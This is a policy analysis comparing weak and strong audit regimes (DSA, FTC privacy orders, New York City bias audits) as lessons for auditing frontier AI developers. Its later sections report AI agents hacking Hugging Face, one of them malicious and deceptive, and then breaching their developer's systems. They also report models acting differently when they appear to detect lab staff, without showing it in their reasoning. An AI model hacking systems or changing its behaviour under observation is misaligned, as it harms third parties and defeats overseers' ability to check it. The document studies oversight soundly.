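The overall opinions look much worse, with 19 of 23 services receiving a negative one in 2025. A few failed duties must usually have been enough, so readers can barely tell from the overall opinion whether a platform has one fault or twenty. Auditors were also inconsistent. X's auditor gave no negative opinion on any single duty, but gave a negative overall opinion because the European Commission had so many investigations open. The auditor for Facebook and Instagram responded to the same problem by giving no overall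 opinion.

The improvement may be real, but KPMG audits some of these platforms and has an interest in showing that audits work. Results can also change sharply for reasons that outsiders cannot easily see. For example, Wikipedia went from being the only platform with no negative opinions in 2024 to having the highest share of them in 2025.

The part of the DSA most like a frontier safety framework requires platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as risks to public health and fundamental rights. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed what all 19 first-round reports concluded about these duties. Most opinions were positive, sometimes with comments. Auditors mostly checked whether the platform had a documented process and had linked each risk to some remedy. For example, platforms must assess the risks of a new feature before launch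 if it is likely to have a critical impact. At least three auditors recommended a clearer policy on when to do this, but didn't say whether any particular feature should have been assessed.

Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, attributes this caution partly to the auditors' criteria. In its audit of Facebook, the accounting firm EY copied the text of the law as the criterion for each duty and added Facebook's own definitions of key terms where they existed. A company is likely to meet a requirement to act "promptly" if it defines the word itself. Under its contract, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation.

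Testing was also limited. EY reported that it had inspected a submission through Facebook's system for reporting illegal content and seen that the sender got a receipt. Holznagel could not tell from such descriptions whether the auditors had tried different devices, inputs or accounts. By law, auditors are supposed to have the expertise to examine algorithms, but EY's report on YouTube expressly gave no opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements, which in an AI audit would exclude most of what matters.

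Zornetta (2026) examined the same 19 reports and found significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency practices, even though transparency duties are more concrete.

One auditor, FTI Consulting, did better. It concluded that X had broken parts of its systemic-risk duties, partly because X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system and advertising affected those risks. X had also claimed to have a separate assessment of data-related risks but never produced it. FTI reached its conclusions even though the Commission was already investigating X. Other auditors had declined to give an opinion when the company they were auditing was under such an investigation, because the Commission might have evidence they hadn't seen. Holznagel lists 14 provisions that EY skipped in its Facebook audit for this reason, and argues that the law doesn't allow auditors to skip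 them.

X refused to follow FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, then replaced FTI with another accounting firm, BDO. BDO gave no opinion on the duties under investigation. Albert sees this as a sign that platforms can discard an inconvenient auditor. X may have had other reasons for the change, but it meant that readers of the second report learned less about X's most serious problems.

The reports did reveal some useful information, such as that Facebook starts blocking people who post illegal content only after seven violations in a year, and then for 24 hours. Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments* calls the first round the most comprehensive and independent analysis of the platforms so far. This praise is compatible with the criticisms, since there was little earlier analysis to compare the reports with.

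This is the closest legal match for an Illinois audit, because the auditor checks a technology company's compliance with broad duties that the company has largely interpreted for itself. Illinois auditors could easily repeat EY's approach by accepting a developer's definition of "extensive internal use". Outsiders would find it harder to catch them, because they can't try out Developer A's Model R the way they can try out Facebook's reporting form.

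### Privacy assessments at Google and Facebook

In 2011 and 2012, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US agency for consumer privacy, ordered Google and Facebook to each run a comprehensive privacy programme and hire an outside assessor to review it every two years. FTC officials described these reviews as audits that would make sure the companies kept their promises.

In *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders*, Gray (2018) found that these audits were weak. Google's assessor checked seven points, including whether Google had a written privacy programme and employees working on it. One piece of evidence was a form for managers to fill in when a privacy problem arose. The assessors relied on "management assertions", so they could certify a company's programme as reasonable because the company said it was. Gray quotes a security expert who compared a similar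 certificate to a high jump over a bar that the jumper had designed. She worked from redacted reports, so the assessors may have done more than she could see.

The accounting firm PwC passed Facebook's privacy controls three times, according to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*. The assessments covered the years in which the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. PwC did warn of one related problem in 2013, that Facebook had shown little evidence of checking device makers' claims about how they used its data. Facebook responded by changing the standard for later assessments.

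In 2019, Facebook agreed to a $5 billion penalty and a new order. Assessors now had to do their own fact-finding, sampling and testing, and identify the evidence behind their findings. They could not rely primarily on what managers told them. Facebook's privacy chief, Protti (2021), explained in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* that the first report under the new rules, by the consulting firm Protiviti, went to the FTC, the Justice Department and a committee of Facebook's board.

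The MLex article *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses* reported that Protiviti found Facebook had laid the foundations of a better programme but had moved too slowly in several areas. Protiviti said it had not relied on managers' assertions. In 2023, the FTC accused the company, by then called Meta, of violating its order in ways including weak risk assessment and security controls. Protiviti's report was evidently the source of many of the allegations, according to the legal commentary *FTC attempts end run to ban Meta from monetizing minors' data* (2023).

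Facebook went from three passes to a report that a regulator could use against it. The new rules on evidence probably contributed, but Facebook also had a different assessor and was under far more scrutiny. The FTC's power to approve the assessor can't explain the difference, because it had the same power when PwC was the assessor.

Facebook's early assessments resemble an audit of a frontier developer against its own safety framework, because in both cases the company sets the standard it is judged against. Neither the Illinois nor the federal compliance list prevents an auditor from accepting managers' word, as long as the report describes this under its methods. The simplest way to improve both lists would be to copy the later rule.

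### New York City's bias audits

Employers in New York City that use certain automated tools for hiring must have an independent auditor calculate how often the tool selects people of each race and sex. The main result is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum ratio.

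In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for audits at 391 employers, and the students found 18. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that play a large enough part in the decision, and employers judge this for themselves. But an employer could also decide not to publish an embarrassing result, and no outsider could tell whether an audit was missing for that reason or because the law didn't apply.

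Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting 116 audits. Just over half included at least one ratio below 0.8. Eighty-three percent were missing the race or sex of some applicants, which can greatly change the result. Suppose the example above also included 50 applicants of unknown sex. If they were all women and none advanced, the women's ratio would be 0.53, but if they all advanced, it would be 1.2. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed for each group in the real audits that all the missing applicants belonged to it and none advanced, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the others, the figure was 28 percent.

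Some audits had little connection to real hiring. At least one used scores from a random number generator. Employers can also rely on an audit of data pooled from several companies, and that data may include few or none of their own applicants. One vendor nevertheless wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias.

The city did little to correct this. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had checked the audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same audits (*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, 2026). *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) had already concluded from 16 interviews with experts and practitioners that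 the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime.

This regime is the least like a frontier audit, because the auditor calculates a statistic about a product and doesn't examine the company's controls. A frontier developer would also find it harder to avoid an audit by deciding that the law doesn't apply, since thresholds for computing power and revenue leave less room for interpretation. But the difference between 1 problem and 17 matters for any audit regime, because it shows that someone competent has to read the reports. In Illinois, the officials who read them will have only redacted copies.

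### Is it too early to require audits?

Accountants had professional standards long before Sarbanes-Oxley, and New York's auditors at least had a formula. Frontier AI still has no standard for what a rigorous audit involves, as the science journalist Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*.

In a letter opposing California's SB 813, the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and EY, argues that the state is doing things in the wrong order. The group says the state should first decide which uses of AI need outside verification and what an auditor should look for, and only then who is qualified. The bill didn't require auditors to have a minimum level of experience, a record of similar work or independently validated methods. A state designation would still make them look credible to customers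 and courts, and might entrench whatever methods they used.

This is a strong argument, and New York is a good example of the danger. A vendor there could use a very limited calculation to claim that its product was unbiased, and the claim was more persuasive because the law had required the audit.

BSA also argues that companies could feel forced to buy voluntary audits. Under the bill, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, it is relevant whether the company had an audit that followed an "identified" standard, so a company without one might look careless. The bill doesn't make clear who identifies the standards. BSA wants the law to say that the lack of an audit can't by itself establish negligence. Lawmakers could add this without giving up the rest of the scheme.

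The main reply to BSA is that many useful checks don't depend on new science. An auditor can already find out whether a company tested a model before releasing it, or whether an engineer approved his own access to the weights. Standards can also develop after a requirement takes effect. The PCAOB issued its first standard for audits of internal controls two years after Sarbanes-Oxley, and replaced it three years later. The Illinois law settles part of BSA's first question, because it applies to a few very large developers and one category of risk.

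BSA would prefer companies to run risk management programmes and write impact assessments. Both are useful, but the company would be judging itself, and Google's and Facebook's early assessments show that an outsider who accepts the company's judgement adds little. BSA also wants governments to build on international standards. A joint committee of two international standards bodies has published more than 20 AI standards, but it isn't clear how much they would help an auditor assess catastrophic risk.

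BSA's argument is stronger against adequacy assessments than against compliance audits. There is no agreed way to decide whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so licensing auditors to make that judgement could give false confidence. It would be reasonable to begin with compliance audits and use their findings to write standards for the harder adequacy assessments.

### The developer chooses and pays

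X changed auditors after a critical report, and other companies could do the same. Rice and Weber found a link between auditors' fees for non-audit work and unreported weaknesses, which suggests that auditors' dependence on their clients is a problem even in a heavily regulated profession.

METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But an assessor can depend on a company in other ways, as METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 shows. In that incident, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in a multi-day hack. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices.

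The investigators needed AI agents to read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text). This used about $400,000 in credits, which OpenAI provided free. The agents reading the transcripts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. They made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, and one of their summaries didn't make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. METR noticed no deliberate lies in their work, but couldn't rule them out.

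OpenAI also chose the inquiry's dates, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact any non-public information. The inquiry excluded the agents' later breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's investigation and planned fixes. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the alert that led OpenAI to its agents came on 19 July, six days after the inquiry's end date. An auditor of internal controls would have most wanted to know why the alert took so long, but that question was outside the inquiry's scope.

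METR acknowledged that it needs good relations with developers and didn't want to discourage others from inviting investigators in. It wrote that these concerns "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process", but that it stood by its conclusions.

There is also evidence that the arrangement worked. When the investigators complained about gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them roughly four times as many transcripts. The published report describes its weaknesses at length, and nothing in it suggests that the credits made the findings more favorable to OpenAI. But OpenAI could have refused any of these requests, and the investigators could only have reported the refusal.

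The $400,000 bill seems affordable for developers of this size, since it is 0.08 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company the Illinois law covers. Semafor, however, treats it as a sign that overseeing AI may be too expensive. The bill is large for a nonprofit, so the source of the money matters. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's credits with Europe's appointment in June of 60 independent experts.

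A regulator could charge every developer a fee and use it to pay auditors and cover their computing costs. It could also appoint auditors for several years, so that a developer couldn't replace one after an unfavorable report. Auditors could depend less on the developer's model by rereading a sample of transcripts themselves or repeating part of the analysis with an open-weight model on their own computers.

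Friendship, as well as money, can make auditors sympathetic to a company. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that such auditors would go for drinks with the staff on Fridays and find it hard to criticise people who had become almost their friends. Yet Chiodo thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents. Rotating the evaluators would help, as would having someone who has never worked at the company review their conclusions.

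### Too few experts, and methods that age

Chiodo argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role. He may be right about adequacy assessments, but an auditor comparing release dates with test dates doesn't need to know how to train a model. Applying his rule there would waste scarce experts on work others can do. There are few frontier developers, so the shortage of experts is less severe than it would be if every company using AI needed an audit.

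Requiring audit firms to have experts doesn't guarantee that the firms will use them. The DSA's auditors were supposed to be able to examine algorithms, but most gave no opinion on them. A reader should check whether the firm had specialists and what they tested.

Experts also have to keep up with the models. In August, Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. The average effect was small, but answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. Some older models' written reasoning showed that they had recognised the user, but newer models' reasoning no longer does, so an auditor's test from last year might miss this behaviour now. Chiodo suggests sampling how models behave when they don't detect that they are being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples don't help anticipate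 new problems, and says the field doesn't really know how to solve this problem.

Semafor argues that laws on AI oversight become outdated almost immediately, which is a good reason not to write particular tests into a statute. New York did so, and its auditors kept producing impact ratios whether or not these reflected how employers used the tools. The EU went too far in the other direction, with systemic-risk duties so open-ended that auditors resorted to checking paperwork. It is better to put lasting requirements, such as access, evidence and disclosure, in the law and leave the tests to rules that a regulator can update every year. Many questions about controls will outlast any test; for example, auditors will probably always need to know who can switch off the monitor.

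### Could the reports become a formality?

A developer could learn to produce the documents its auditor asks for and change nothing else. The older regimes give plenty of reason to worry about this. Google's assessor counted a form as evidence of privacy protection, and one New York auditor announced that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by that auditor in which a tool had failed.

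Facebook's assessments became more critical after the FTC changed the rules, and FTI wrote a tough report even though many others under the same law were soft. How critical a report is seems to depend heavily on what the auditor has to prove and whether anyone supports an auditor who proves it. The European Commission could have told auditors that they may not skip duties that are under investigation, but Albert wrote that it had not formally addressed the issue as of December 2025.

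Regulators also have to avoid punishing companies for disclosing problems. The companies that warned investors about their controls were more likely to end up in court than those that stayed silent. The same could happen in Illinois, where a developer has a strong incentive to talk its auditor out of reporting a material deviation. The FRONTIER Act would protect an IVO that reports a problem, but not the developer that admits to it. Lower penalties for problems revealed through an audit, and higher ones for problems the company hid from its auditor, would make it safer for developers to disclose problems than to hide them.

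After a serious safety incident, an AI regulator could test whether audits have become a formality by checking whether the developer's last audit report mentioned the control that failed. Accounting has a similar test. *Material weakness disclosures and restatement announcements* reports that in 2015 the PCAOB treated restatements after fraud or other misconduct as a bad sign for audit quality if nobody had reported a material weakness beforehand. With so few AI developers, the percentage of failed controls that audit reports had mentioned would mean little for years. Officials could still learn a lot from each case by asking whether the auditor never looked at the control, looked and missed the fault, or found it and left it out of the report.
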